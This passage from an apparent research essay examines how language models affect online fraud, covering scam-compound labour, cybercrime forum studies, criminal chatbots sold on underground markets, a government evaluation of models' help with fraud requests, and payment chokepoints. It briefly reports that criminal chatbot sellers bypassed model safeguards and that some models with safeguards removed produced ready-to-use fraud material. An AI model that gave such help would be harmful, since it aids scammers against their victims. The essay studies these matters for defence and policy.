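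On Herley's curve, the number of victims falls faster than the share of people who would pay. If saturation cuts that share from one in ten to one in a hundred, the number of victims falls about 24-fold, because the scammer also has to be choosier about whom to approach. If language models make conversation ten times cheaper at the same time, the scammer can be as unselective as before, and the number of victims falls only tenfold.

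Cheaper conversations also make it worthwhile to steal smaller sums. If one person in a hundred pays and each conversation costs 30 cents, a scammer has to collect at least $30 per payer after fees to break even. At 1.5 cents per conversation, the minimum is $1.50, although the cost of accounts would raise both figures. Fraud may therefore spread to poorer people and places that scammers used to ignore. According to the Associated Press' *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), Koorimannil's targets included a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, who was probably not rich.

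Defenders can use models to make victims scarcer. Herley proposed in 2012 that they add false targets to the population, and models now make this practical. *Send to which account?* (2025) reports on a system that held 2,638 conversations with real scammers over five months. In the simulation by Satyam and colleagues, scamming stopped paying once about 58% of contacts were decoys. Real decoys are far below that level, given that Koorimannil alone had some 50,000 targets in a month. As conversation becomes cheaper, decoys also become much less useful for wasting scammers' time but more useful for finding their accounts. In the simulation, cutting the scammer's costs to an eighth raised the scammer's payoff per conversation by more than a third. But the decoys learned account details in 32% of their conversations instead of 22%, because a scammer who pays little for each message stays longer.

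Total reported losses show no sign of saturation yet. Satyam and colleagues cite US Federal Trade Commission figures in which reported fraud losses rose from $12 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion in cyber-enabled losses in 2025, up 26%, and more than a million complaints for the first time. These figures are weak evidence against saturation, because total losses can rise even as a smaller share of the people contacted pay, as long as scammers contact enough additional people. Cheap conversation would produce this pattern. A better test would be the share of contacted people who pay each year, which complaints to the authorities can't show.

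### What happens to the captives

Whether models reduce forced labor depends partly on whether senior staff and launderers can handle more work. If they can't, a division whose operators become twice as productive needs only half as many operators. If they can, each captive brings in twice as much for the same spending on food and guards, so the division has a reason to hold more people. A program that replaces operators outright would reduce the demand for captives in either case, unless captors kept them for ransom.

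Ling Li, a researcher on scam compounds and a co-author of the insider study, expects AI to replace scam workers. She told Ang (2025), in *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes*, that AI already wrote and sent the first messages in some centers and might eventually take over the later steps. Gressel and colleagues expect police raids to speed up the change, since software doesn't need a dormitory that police can find. Both predictions come from people who know the compounds well, but neither includes a count of workers already replaced.

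The evidence that each captive is becoming more valuable is also indirect. Some operations already use translation and monitoring software, and if a tool doubles what a worker can do, a boss can double the target. Survivors interviewed for UN Human Rights' *A Wicked Problem* (2026) described having to meet daily targets worth thousands of dollars to avoid punishment, according to JURIST's *UN calls human trafficking for cyber-scam operations a 'wicked problem'*. Captives cannot bargain for a share of any gain, but nobody has shown that targets rose after operations adopted models.

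UN agencies have measured how many people are trapped and who they are, and these figures show no decline. In July 2026, the Associated Press's *Criminal gangs luring hundreds of thousands of people to work* reported that the caseload of the UN's International Organization for Migration was growing. That is some evidence against a fall in demand for workers, but a caseload also grows when raids free more people or more survivors find help.

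The estimates of the total don't show a trend either. *Inside the compounds of Asia's $10 billion scam industry* (Wu, 2025) repeats the UN human rights office's 2023 figures of at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia. The newer figure of 300,000 covers the whole region, so the difference doesn't show an increase. Wu also quotes an activist who has rescued forced laborers as saying that syndicates find new ones if nobody arrests the people in charge. If so, a raid without those arrests mostly leads to new captives replacing the freed ones.

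Fraud operations still seem to want skilled people. Amy Pope, the head of IOM, said in July 2026 that recruiters target people who speak English well and often hold degrees, UN News (2026) reports. *Forced into Crime* (2026), a statement from ICAT, the group that coordinates UN and other agencies on trafficking, also describes victims as often educated, multilingual and digitally skilled. Recruiters would have less reason to look for language skills if translation software had made those skills unnecessary. Educated workers may be more persuasive or quicker with the software, or recruiters may just be following old habits. The continued demand for skilled people fits better with operations using models to assist their workers than with operations being about to replace them.

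If automation does come, it may not free the people it replaces. Stephanie Baroud, a criminal intelligence analyst at Interpol, told Ang that criminals would use their trafficking networks for other purposes. Li expects that if compounds need fewer captives, governments will lose interest in fighting the fraud, and police will lose the escaped workers who tell them how it operates. Governments have put pressure on Thailand, Cambodia and Myanmar largely because their own citizens were in danger, as after the kidnapping of the Chinese actor Wang Xing in January 2025. Li's prediction hasn't come true so far. ICAT devoted its July 2026 statement for the World Day against Trafficking in Persons to scam centers, but hundreds of thousands of people were still in them, so the prediction hasn't really been tested.

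## Do language models bring in new offenders or make existing ones more productive?

Language models make it cheaper to converse with victims, which helps fraud operations that already have accounts, launderers and somewhere to send their victims. They might also let in people who could never have started such an operation because they wrote poor English or couldn't build a website. The difference matters because police can pursue a growing group much as they do now, but would need other methods against thousands of people working alone. So far, the evidence that models make existing offenders more productive is stronger than the evidence that they bring in new ones. However, almost nobody has directly measured whether more people are entering fraud, and the best study of this looked mainly at coding, which newcomers could already buy.

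### What a newcomer could buy before ChatGPT

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces the history of the skill barrier in cybercrime. In the 1980s, small numbers of enthusiasts wrote their own tools and broke into corporate and government networks. In the 1990s, beginners started out with tools written by more experienced hackers, often without understanding them. The tools were hard to use, so a second business grew up in helping customers run them. Sellers then found it more profitable to bundle the tools and the help as a service. Since the 2000s, a few poorly paid employees with almost no technical skill have been able to run some kinds of cybercrime.

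Fraudsters could also hire web developers instead of learning to make websites themselves. Modern Ghana describes research on developers in Cameroon who build online shops for fraudsters, many of which offer pedigree puppies and exotic birds that don't exist.

*Contextual Classification of Cybercriminal Posts Using Large Language Models* (Cherupalli, Grubbs and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what suppliers sold to tech-support scammers, who pretend to be from a company such as Microsoft and charge for fixing a computer that has nothing wrong with it. The researchers collected 381,843 posts from 96 Facebook groups, dating from April 2015 to March 2024, and used an open-weight model to sort the English ones. The model's labels were about 98% accurate on 100 posts that a person had also labeled. Money laundering accounted for 22% of the posts, and victims' contact details for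 another 22%. Other posts dealt with mass emails and texts, pop-up ads that frighten people into calling, toll-free numbers, fake documents and websites. About 7% were job ads, mostly for people to take the calls, so a newcomer with money could even hire others to talk to victims. Of the 96 groups, 37 date from 2015, long before ChatGPT.

People in these groups discussed laundering more than any other topic. The study doesn't separate offers from requests, so the laundering posts could come from many launderers or from many scammers looking for one.

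It was easy to buy in the groups but hard to do so safely, because they had no verified identities, feedback system or guarantee of delivery. Of the 30,764 people who posted, 48% did so only once, while the most active 1% wrote 44.5% of the posts. Some of the one-time posters may have found a partner and moved to private messages, but the pattern would also fit beginners who tried once and gave up.

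*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) explains why beginners do badly in such markets. It reinterprets other researchers' records of chat channels where people sold stolen card numbers and phishing kits at prices that made no sense. In one exchange, 40,000 financial accounts holding $10 million were valued at less than $500. If the accounts were any good, someone would have emptied them or paid far more. Herley and Florêncio concluded that buyers could not tell good sellers from cheats.

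The market for lemons (bad used cars), a standard economic model, can explain why fraud kits might not sell. Suppose that kits are worth anything from $0 to $100 to their sellers, spread evenly, and that each is worth 50% more to buyers. If buyers could see the quality, every kit would sell. They can't, so all kits have the same price. At $80, only sellers whose kits are worth less than $80 to them will sell. The average kit on offer is then worth $40 to its seller and $60 to a buyer, who won't pay $80 for it. If the price falls to $60, the better kits leave the market and the average kit is worth only $45 to a buyer. Buyers refuse at every lower price for the same reason, so nobody trades.

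Real criminal markets don't collapse completely, but the risk of being cheated lowers the expected return on every deal. Established groups avoid this loss by trading repeatedly with partners who deliver. Newcomers have no such partners, so they end up in the bottom tier of the market with the cheats. Some phishing kits, for example, contained hidden code that sent the stolen passwords to the kit's author as well as to the customer.

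Guarantee marketplaces have since reduced this tax by holding payments in escrow. That probably helped newcomers without contacts more than a language model can, since one can't vouch for a stranger or make a launderer hand over the money. Running an operation also takes business sense, and Hughes and colleagues argue that logistics, administration and entrepreneurial ability matter more to success in cybercrime than coding does.

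Many people who could commit online fraud never try. *Factors influencing involvement in cyber-frauds in west Africa*, a study based on 36 interviews with fraudsters, officials and NGO staff, attributes young men's entry to economic pressure, role models, the attitudes of family and friends, and a lack of formal social control. Language models don't directly change any of these. Language is the most obvious thing they supply that newcomers used to lack.

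### Three years of forum threads

Hughes and colleagues provide the main evidence on whether language models bring in new offenders. They searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for terms such as "GPT" and "artificial intelligence". They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Many of these threads are barely about AI, because one matching post was enough to include a whole thread.

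Two researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They chose 300 at random and 300 to cover the range of topics. The other 2,603 were threads that an open-weight model had classified as about AI-assisted coding or hacking. One researcher also went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

The model selected 81% of the threads that the researchers read closely, so the sample can't show how common any activity is. Hughes and colleagues say the model's selection would have been wholly misleading on its own. The model's more precise labels, such as those for cases in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, were also nearly always wrong. But the lopsided sample strengthens the main finding, because the researchers looked specifically for people whom AI had helped into cybercrime and found no significant evidence of novices succeeding with it.

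Novices on the forums mostly asked for free access to chatbots, speculated about the future of hacking, or posted attempts that experienced users mocked. The people who reported useful results generally already knew how to program, and many were describing their day jobs or hobby projects. Chatbots saved them time on tasks they would otherwise have done by searching the web or copying code. Several warned that someone who can't read code won't know which part of it has broken. Beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts, which the forums had been supplying for years.

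Hughes and colleagues also doubt that chatbots can replace the forums as a place to learn crime. Newcomers go there for company and a shared identity as much as for information, and many users dislike talking to a machine.

Research on online forums found that people were using language models in schemes that earn little per attempt and therefore need volume. Forum users had models fill websites with text to earn advertising money, write e-books to sell, and make social media bots harder to recognize. Some of these schemes earned a few hundred dollars a week, and some weren't fraud at all. The schemes were already heavily automated, and website operators had turned to AI partly because their income per page was falling. The models made people already in the business more productive, though this may only have kept their income from dropping further.

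The activity on the forums closest to organized fraud is a mixture of romance scams and a trade in which people pose as women selling intimate images and chat. Users described writing messages with language models and cloning voices. They also said a complicated question could expose a chatbot and customers had become warier of automated conversation. Some advised charging more for a real person. One user bet that 4,995 out of 5,000 people would fail trying to copy a successful AI-generated influencer.

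### What the forums can't show

Because anyone can join these forums, researchers can read them and professional groups have little reason to use them. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data offer little direct insight into AI use in consumer and corporate fraud. For example, chat operators in Southeast Asian compounds used ChatGPT every day, but the forum threads don't show this.

People who succeed may also keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were bringing real gains, someone would be selling the method, as forum users have done with earlier techniques. This argument is good for tools that are hard to build, but weaker for an ordinary chatbot, which a newcomer can use without buying anything from another criminal. When forum users asked for AI bots that browse websites like a human, others generally told them to use mainstream companies' products, so there was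 no criminal market to observe.

A lack of forum discussion is also hard to interpret. Threads about generating articles with AI peaked early and then declined steadily, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that people stopped discussing the technique because it worked. Early reports of success support this reading. A lack of discussion elsewhere therefore can't by itself show a lack of use. A newcomer who got all the necessary help from a chatbot might never join a forum, and several forums were already losing users.

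The data end in December 2025, and some of the complaints about AI-written code that Hughes and colleagues quote date from 2024. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so a beginner today may get further. The researchers also wrote that a major innovation could break out in 2026.

The study's largest gap for fraud is that it covers code much more than language. Someone who could never write a convincing message in German may now be able to, but wouldn't appear in a thread about coding assistants. The search terms were also in English, apart from product names. The finding that models do little for novice hackers is solid for 2022–2025, but it can't be extended to novice fraudsters without more evidence.

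For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a darknet discussion site modeled on Reddit, from February 2018 to January 2026. The communities cover hacking, stolen cards, fraud methods, fake documents, banks and laundering. Only 1,102 posts and comments (0.3%) contained an AI-related term, and 62% of these were in the hacking community. The monthly number did rise about 20-fold after ChatGPT came out.

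The bank community mentioned AI three times in eight years, and the laundering community five times. At the overall rate for the nine communities, there would have been about 19 and 33 mentions. A keyword search misses anyone who uses a chatbot without saying so, but that should be true in every community. Laundering posts also typically drew four replies, compared with two or three elsewhere. Sundriyal and colleagues can't say why, but one of their suggestions is that each case needs its own advice. If so, people still turn to each other for help with getting paid.

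Hughes and colleagues suggest another way AI could bring in new offenders. From mid-2025, forum users increasingly worried about losing programming work to AI. Layoffs could push skilled developers into fraud, and they would be new offenders who hadn't needed a model's help. The study documents this worry but doesn't show that developers have moved into crime because of layoffs.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

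If language models made it easier to enter fraud, they most likely did so through products made for people who couldn't manage alone. Sellers began advertising chatbots for criminals in 2023. In *Malla*, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 25 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums between April and October 2023, and obtained samples of nine services. Evil-GPT cost $10, WolfGPT cost $150, and WormGPT cost €109 a month. Instead of building their own models, some sellers used an open-weight model without safeguards, and others bypassed the safeguards of an existing model. According to Hughes and colleagues, the study covered 212 services that ran on only eight underlying systems.

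Users of criminal chatbots were soon disappointed. The threads that Hughes and colleagues read contain many requests for free access but hardly any accounts of successful use. In 2024, people who said they had developed one much-publicized product wrote that it was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT, and that anyone could get similar results for free from the same open model. Discussion of such products declined from early 2024, and users turned to mainstream chatbots instead, although the safeguards on those became harder to get around. On Dread, the names of five criminal chatbots came up a total of 109 times in eight years, while "ChatGPT" came up 375 times.

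By 2026, buyers could learn little about a criminal AI tool from its name. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Rapid7, describes most of these tools as repackaged public models. WormGPT's creator shut it down in August 2023, but other sellers still use the name for products that share none of its code. The cheapest subscriptions cost a few dozen dollars, and the most elaborate systems cost thousands. Rapid7 considers some of the tools useful and others little more than hype, and it expects sellers to rebrand often.

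This closely resembles the market that Herley and Florêncio described. Buyers can't judge the product beforehand or tell from a familiar name who is selling it. Some therefore pay a monthly fee for something they could have got for free. Others, especially at the cheap end of the market, use free tools or stolen accounts for legitimate AI services, according to Rapid7. So the criminal chatbot market is poor evidence on whether AI helps newcomers, because the useful product is the ordinary chatbot.

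### Asking models for help with a fraud

Researchers at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested how much help language models give would-be fraudsters (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*). They wrote requests for three crimes: a romance scam, impersonating a chief executive to get an employee to transfer money, and identity theft. Each crime had versions for a person without technical skills, a person with them, and an organized group. Each run consisted of 12 requests in a fixed order, from planning the crime to expanding it.

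The team tested 14 models in this way, in 20,088 evaluations. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales developed with law-enforcement experts. One scale measured how ready the material was to use, and the other measured how far the answer went beyond an ordinary web search. A 1 meant the model had refused or not responded, and a 4 on the first scale meant a criminal could use the material immediately.

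| | Scored 1 or 2 | Scored 4 or more | Scored 4 or more, models with safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to use | 88.5% | 5.6% | 22.5% |
| Better than a web search | 67.5% | 7.5% | 10.7% |

The models gave more help when requests hid their purpose than when they were openly criminal, but still not much. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models give minimal practical help with complex crimes, and that this depends more on safety training than on how capable or new a model is.

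The AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, goes a little further and attributes the few ready-to-use answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The numbers in the paper are hard to reconcile with that. The totals imply 31 combinations of model and settings, two of which were models with their safeguards removed. If each combination got the same number of requests, those two produced about 6% of all answers. Since 22.5% of their answers were ready to use, their ready-to-use answers made up about 1.5% of all answers, compared with 5.6% for all models together. Other open-weight models with weak safeguards presumably produced some of the rest, but to produce nearly all of it they would have had to be more helpful than the models with no safeguards.

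The type of offender hardly affected the scores. On the scale that Mai and colleagues used, the largest difference between types was about a fourteenth of the largest difference between models. No beginners took part in the study. The researchers wrote requests as if a beginner had sent them, and nobody tried to use the answers, so the scores don't show whether models help beginners and experts equally. The comparison with a web search also relied on experts' judgment, since nobody did the searches.

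The test also covered requests for plans, false identities and ways to avoid detection, and working fraudsters may not need this kind of help. Insiders from the scam compounds mainly used ChatGPT to translate, polish and draft messages, which rarely look criminal on their own. Most of the models in Squire's benchmark carried out a simple scam when told to play the seller. A model that gives poor advice on how to commit fraud can therefore still be useful for chatting with victims.

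Mai and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier and left out images, voices and video. To measure how much a language model helps newcomers, researchers would need volunteers with no experience of fraud. They could give half of them a model and the other half a search engine, then have each volunteer try to get a small, refundable payment from someone who had agreed to take part.

### The claims of security firms

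Security companies are much more confident that AI lets newcomers in. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a study by the company Human Security, whose researchers bought and took apart a kit for a phone farm, a bank of phones that one person controls from a computer. They estimated that a scam outfit could run one for $2,790 a month. In their view, AI removes the old barriers by writing the automation scripts and handling the conversations, so the operator no longer needs technical skill, fluent English or a team.

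The company took the kit apart, so this is good evidence that the equipment works and is on open sale. But Muncaster's article gives no figures on who buys it, how many buyers are new to fraud, or whether they make money. The cost looks like a barrier. Wallet-drainer affiliates averaged around $700 a month per account, and the median affiliate of the GlavMed pharmacy program made less than that in a year. Someone who earned that little would lose about $2,000 a month or more on a phone farm, although phone farms support different schemes, some of which may pay far better.

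Human Security sells protection against bots and fake accounts, and Rapid7 sells security software and services, so both benefit if companies believe that a wave of new attackers is coming. Their claims are still worth considering because their staff see attacks that academics don't. Rapid7 is also fairly skeptical about the tools, but still writes that AI expands the range of people who can carry out criminal tasks. Its report describes what products offer and doesn't count newcomers.

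People who fight abuse on online platforms largely agree with the companies. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders (2026)*, an interview study, reports that trust-and-safety experts worried about lower barriers to entry. One expected to see more individual fraudsters, including people who hadn't committed fraud before. Another said that scammers are scamming more because it has become easier and cheaper, which describes existing offenders as well as new ones. These experts are informed, but when they see more scams on a platform, they usually can't tell how many people are behind them.

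Publicity about easy money may by itself draw newcomers into fraud. Herley and Florêncio argued that defenders attract new offenders when they exaggerate the rewards of cybercrime. These newcomers end up in the bottom tier, where they earn very little, but companies and their customers still have to spend money defending against them. Claims that anyone can now run a scam with a chatbot could have the same effect. If so, the number of people attempting fraud could rise without much change in the amount stolen.

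### Why loss totals can't settle it

Total losses are the product of three numbers:

*losses* = *offenders* × *victims per offender* × *average loss per victim*

Suppose that 10,000 offenders each defraud 20 people a year of $5,000 each, for a total of $1 billion. If the total doubles, there may be 20,000 offenders, or the same 10,000 may each be defrauding 40 people. The annual totals from the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission can't distinguish between these two cases, because they come from victims' complaints and victims rarely know who defrauded them.

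Counts of AI-related complaints are an unreliable measure of how much fraud involves AI. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of over $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the losses that the FBI recorded. The true share is probably much higher, because victims can only report AI use that they notice, and chat operators who polish their messages with ChatGPT leave no sign of it. The count will also rise as people hear more about AI scams, even if the scams don't change.

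News reports often attribute rising losses to AI. Rainbow Radio's *Mobile money fraud drives African cybercrime losses to $484 million* (2026), about an Interpol report, links the more than doubling of losses over two years to criminals' growing use of AI. But it also mentions that millions of people have recently gained access to mobile services. More people with money on their phones would raise losses even if the offenders and their tools had stayed the same.

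Reports from the public have similar limits. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu, Butler and colleagues, 2026) draws on 175,430 scam conversations that people posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. Scams that try to start a conversation grew by about 100% a year, and scams that rely on a link by 57%. Less labor per conversation would produce that difference, but so would the growth of the scam compounds. Lu and Butler note that the overall increase may reflect more reporting as well as more scams. Their collection also starts partway through 2020 with thin coverage, which exaggerates any growth rate measured from that year. A complete count of messages still wouldn't show how many people sent them.

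### Data that could

Other records would give different results depending on whether models are bringing in newcomers or making existing offenders more productive.

| Measure | If models bring in newcomers | If existing offenders become more productive | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders among those arrested for fraud | Their share rises, especially among people with no ties to a group | Their share stays about the same | Beginners are easier to catch, and police priorities change |
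| Kit sales and prices | More first-time buyers | Existing customers buy more or switch to larger packages | Models also make kits cheaper to build, so prices can fall while demand rises |
| Earnings per affiliate | More affiliates, with a lower median | About as many affiliates, each earning more | One person can hold several accounts |
| Languages targeted | Small, new groups write in languages they don't speak | Large groups add languages | Translation shows that the language barrier has fallen, not who benefits |

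Wallet drainers offer the most practical test because their payments are public. Researchers have traced 6,087 affiliate accounts. They could count how many received their first payment each month and calculate how much a typical new account went on to earn. That would show whether the number of entrants has grown since models improved, though drainers rely more on web pages than on conversation. The published data end in April 2025.

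Records from the forum Dread could show whether beginners stay active longer than they used to. Sundriyal and colleagues found that most accounts take part in only one stage of fraud, and that accounts active in fewer than three stages typically post twice and disappear within a day. They don't report how this changed after 2022. If chatbots were helping newcomers through the early difficulties, more of them might stay, unless they no longer needed the forum.

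Arrest records would be the most direct evidence, but somebody has to compile them. *Examining fifty cases of convicted online romance fraud offenders* uses the case files of 50 people convicted in Nigeria, so researchers can get access to such files. Fifty are too few to reveal a trend, but a larger set covering the years before and after 2022 could show when each person started, whether they worked alone and what tools the police found. Researchers would have to leave out raids on scam compounds or count them separately, because many of the people found there are captives.

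Language is the barrier to fraud that models are most likely to have lowered, but it is also where existing studies are least able to detect a change. Lu and Butler discarded messages that weren't in English, and Cherupalli and colleagues did the same with the Facebook posts, because their sorting software worked only in English. Searching the same archives for scams in languages that few scammers speak could show how quickly fraud has spread to new populations. Researchers would still have to link the messages to particular groups, through shared phone numbers or payment accounts, to find out whether the senders were new.

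## Can fraud be stopped where the money moves?

Newcomers and established groups alike have to receive the money they steal. A language model can write to the victim, but it can't supply a bank account in someone else's name. That makes payments an obvious place to look for a chokepoint, meaning a part of the trade that many operations depend on and cannot quickly replace. Four tests help to identify one:

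- How many operations depend on it?
- How few suppliers does it have?
- How long does it take to replace?
- Can a law or a company reach it?

Messaging accounts are a poor target for enforcement because, although every romance scam needs them, an operation can quickly buy more. An army officer who protects a scam compound may be irreplaceable, but he is also a poor target because foreign police usually can't arrest him.

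### Three banks behind the spam

The first study to compare the links of an online criminal trade this way was *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011), which looked at junk email. The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010 and used software to visit the sites. They sorted the pages selling drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software by the affiliate program behind them. Then they placed more than 100 orders and asked the bank that had issued their cards where the money went. They got an answer for 76 purchases, and those payments had gone to only 13 banks.

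The team then estimated how much of the spam could no longer lead to a sale if the largest suppliers at each step refused service. Three banks handled payments for the goods in more than 95% of the spam, and one bank in Azerbaijan handled over 60%. Other steps were concentrated too. One Russian company, for instance, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domain names.

Banks differed from domain sellers mainly in how long they took to replace. Levchenko and colleagues measured the damage from losing a supplier as the cost of replacing it plus the revenue lost in the meantime. A new domain name cost less than a dollar in bulk, and thousands of companies offered hosting. Opening a new account to accept card payments took between five days and several weeks, and few banks knowingly accepted such customers.

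For a hypothetical pharmacy program with sales of $1 million a month, losing a domain name costs about a dollar. Losing its bank for three weeks costs about $700,000 in sales, although most of that would have gone to affiliates and suppliers. The program may also forfeit the money that the bank holds back against refunds and fines, which is another $600,000 if the bank holds 10% of sales for 180 days.

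The 95% figure is a share of spam, not of sales. It also assumes that all sites in one program used the same bank, because the researchers didn't order from every site. Their purchases support this assumption, with two exceptions. It was less certain whether anyone could make the banks stop, and how the sellers would respond.

### Cutting off the cards

Visa and the owners of the copied brands soon tried to stop the fraud at the payment stage. In June 2011, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, set stricter conditions for banks that served them and raised its fines. Brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which traced the seller's bank and told it to act. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programs through this period. The researchers tried to place 676 orders over about two years, and 429 went through. They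 also knew when many of the complaints had arrived, so they could check what happened afterward.

All but a few of the accounts that drew complaints disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened when the researchers ordered from the same program again, and it includes accounts that closed without a complaint for comparison.

| Next order | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
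|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through at another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order went through | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly led to sellers losing their bank, but they rarely ended card sales. The gap between 18% and 21% could be due to chance. It was wider among sellers of pirated software (6 of 16 accounts against 8 of 44), but those numbers are too small to show much.

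The sellers' own statements are better evidence that the software campaign worked. One program told its affiliates in late November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian-language forum soon wrote that every such program had closed. In fact, at least two survived by dropping the complaining company's products. McCoy and colleagues credit the campaign's thoroughness. A large software maker pursued every program and every new account a program opened, so no bank had a reason to take on a customer that would bring immediate trouble.

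The campaign against the pharmacies was less consistent, and most of them survived, though with losses. A program that changed banks could lose more than $1 million in held-back money. One program began to demand photo identification from new customers, probably to screen out test buyers, and an affiliate complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through. Krebs on Security (2012) describes the manager of another program explaining to puzzled affiliates on a forum why the pharmacies struggled to keep their card processing.

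The pharmacies also adapted by disguising their payments. In 2010, close to 90% of pharmacy transactions carried the correct category code. Two years later, nearly 70% carried a wrong one. McCoy (2016) reported in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* that by January 2016, specialist firms had emerged that accepted cards for sellers of counterfeit goods. The trade took years to find new suppliers, while a seller can replace a lost domain name in minutes.

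This method is harder to use against organized fraud than against a pharmacy, because organized fraud doesn't depend on cards alone. The investment call centers took money through shell companies with accounts at major banks, and romance baiting relies heavily on cryptocurrency. But test purchases would still work where the money goes through a bank, because an investigator who made the usual first deposit of about $250 would learn which bank had received it.

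### Why thieves need money mules

Banks also limit what a thief can do with a stolen password, though less visibly. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, start from Regulation E, an American rule that makes banks refund customers for unauthorized electronic transfers, minus at most $50 if the customer reports the theft promptly. A bank can afford these refunds only if it can normally reverse or trace a transfer. Otherwise a dishonest customer could send her savings to another account of her own, report a theft, and double her money. Banks therefore make irreversible payments difficult, for example by requiring the customer to appear in person and sign.

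The thief needs somebody else to make the irreversible payment. Suppose he sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as a commission and wires him $8,100. When the victim reports the theft, the bank refunds her and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The thief's $8,100 has in effect come from the mule, who is now that much in debt.

Florêncio and Herley conclude that the supply of mules, not passwords, limits account theft. One network of infected computers was collecting about 300,000 bank passwords a year. A reporter who had interviewed over 150 mules found that most handled a single transfer and were worth slightly less than $10,000 each to the gang. At one transfer per mule, using a year's passwords from this network would have required about 300,000 mules. A 2010 Cisco report put the ratio of stolen passwords to available mules as high as 10,000 to 1.

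Florêncio and Herley also argue that stolen passwords sold for 5% of the account balance or less because there were too few money mules to use them. The low prices are weaker evidence, since the two had earlier attributed them to buyers' fear of being cheated, and both explanations could be true. Phishers' choice of targets supports the argument better. *Phishing and Money Mules* reports that 40% of phishing sites in 2007 imitated PayPal, while less than 1% imitated any of the four largest American investment firms. The investment firms held far more money, but PayPal made it easy to send money to strangers.

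Persuading a victim is different from stealing a password, because the victim sends the money himself and Regulation E generally doesn't cover him. The fraud operation still wants an account that doesn't lead to its own door. What it can take in a month is then the smaller of two amounts:

*takings* = min(*V* × *S*, *M* × *K*)

Here *V* is the number of victims ready to pay, *S* is the average payment, *M* is the number of mule accounts, and *K* is the amount each account passes on before the bank freezes it. Suppose an operation has 100 accounts that can each pass on $10,000, and it persuades 80 victims to pay $10,000 each. It takes $800,000, and it would lose nothing if banks closed ten of its accounts. If a language model doubles the number of victims to 160, they are ready to pay $1.6 million, but only $1 million can get through. Each account that a bank closes then costs the operation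 $10,000. So when language models make persuasion easier, the shortage of mules matters more, and closing accounts becomes a better use of a bank's time.

Cryptocurrency weakens the argument. A victim who buys it and sends it to a fake trading platform has made the irreversible payment himself, so the operation doesn't need a mule to receive it. It needs mules or a willing exchange later, to turn the cryptocurrency into cash. A shortage of mules matters at that stage, when the money may already be in another country.

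Rivalries among scam groups are some evidence that moving money is still a bottleneck. Amerhauser and Goodwin found little friction between competing groups except over payment channels and money laundering. Groups seem to have no need to fight over victims, who are plentiful. The finding comes from case studies, so it doesn't show how common such conflicts are. Amerhauser and Goodwin also suggest that competition could spread if growing awareness of scams shrinks the pool of victims.

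### Closing the marketplaces

Guarantee marketplaces bring many launderers and their customers together, so closing one might hurt many operations at once. Reddick reports that Huione Guarantee had handled $31 billion by the time it closed. In 2025, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, named the wider Huione group's payment company a primary money laundering concern, a step toward cutting it off from American banks. Telegram removed the marketplace that spring.

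TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026) tracks payments afterward. Volume at Huione Guarantee, by then renamed Haowang, fell by nearly 100%. Volume at a rival, Tudou Guarantee, fell about 74% before it shut down. Meanwhile, daily payments into Xinbi Guarantee nearly doubled between May 12 and December 22, 2025.

Those percentages show that trade moved within about seven months, but not how much. TRM Labs doesn't give the daily volumes in dollars. If Huione had been taking in three times as much as Xinbi each day, a doubling at Xinbi would have replaced only a third of Huione's volume. Some of Xinbi's growth may have come from new customers, and some of Huione's trade may have gone to smaller marketplaces.

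Accounts differ on how Xinbi survived. TRM Labs reports that Telegram banned it along with its rivals and that it recovered. Reddick reports that Telegram ignored researchers' pleas to act against it. Xinbi also prepared for a future ban. From about June 2025, it began moving its merchants and launderers to a separate encrypted messaging app, SafeW, and it launched its own payment wallet, which required no identification. In December 2025 alone, the wallet took in $94.6 million.

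Sanctions by one country did little to deter vendors. Britain sanctioned Xinbi on March 26, 2026. IntelFusions reports that Tajin Group left Dabai Guarantee that April and reopened on Xinbi about a month later.

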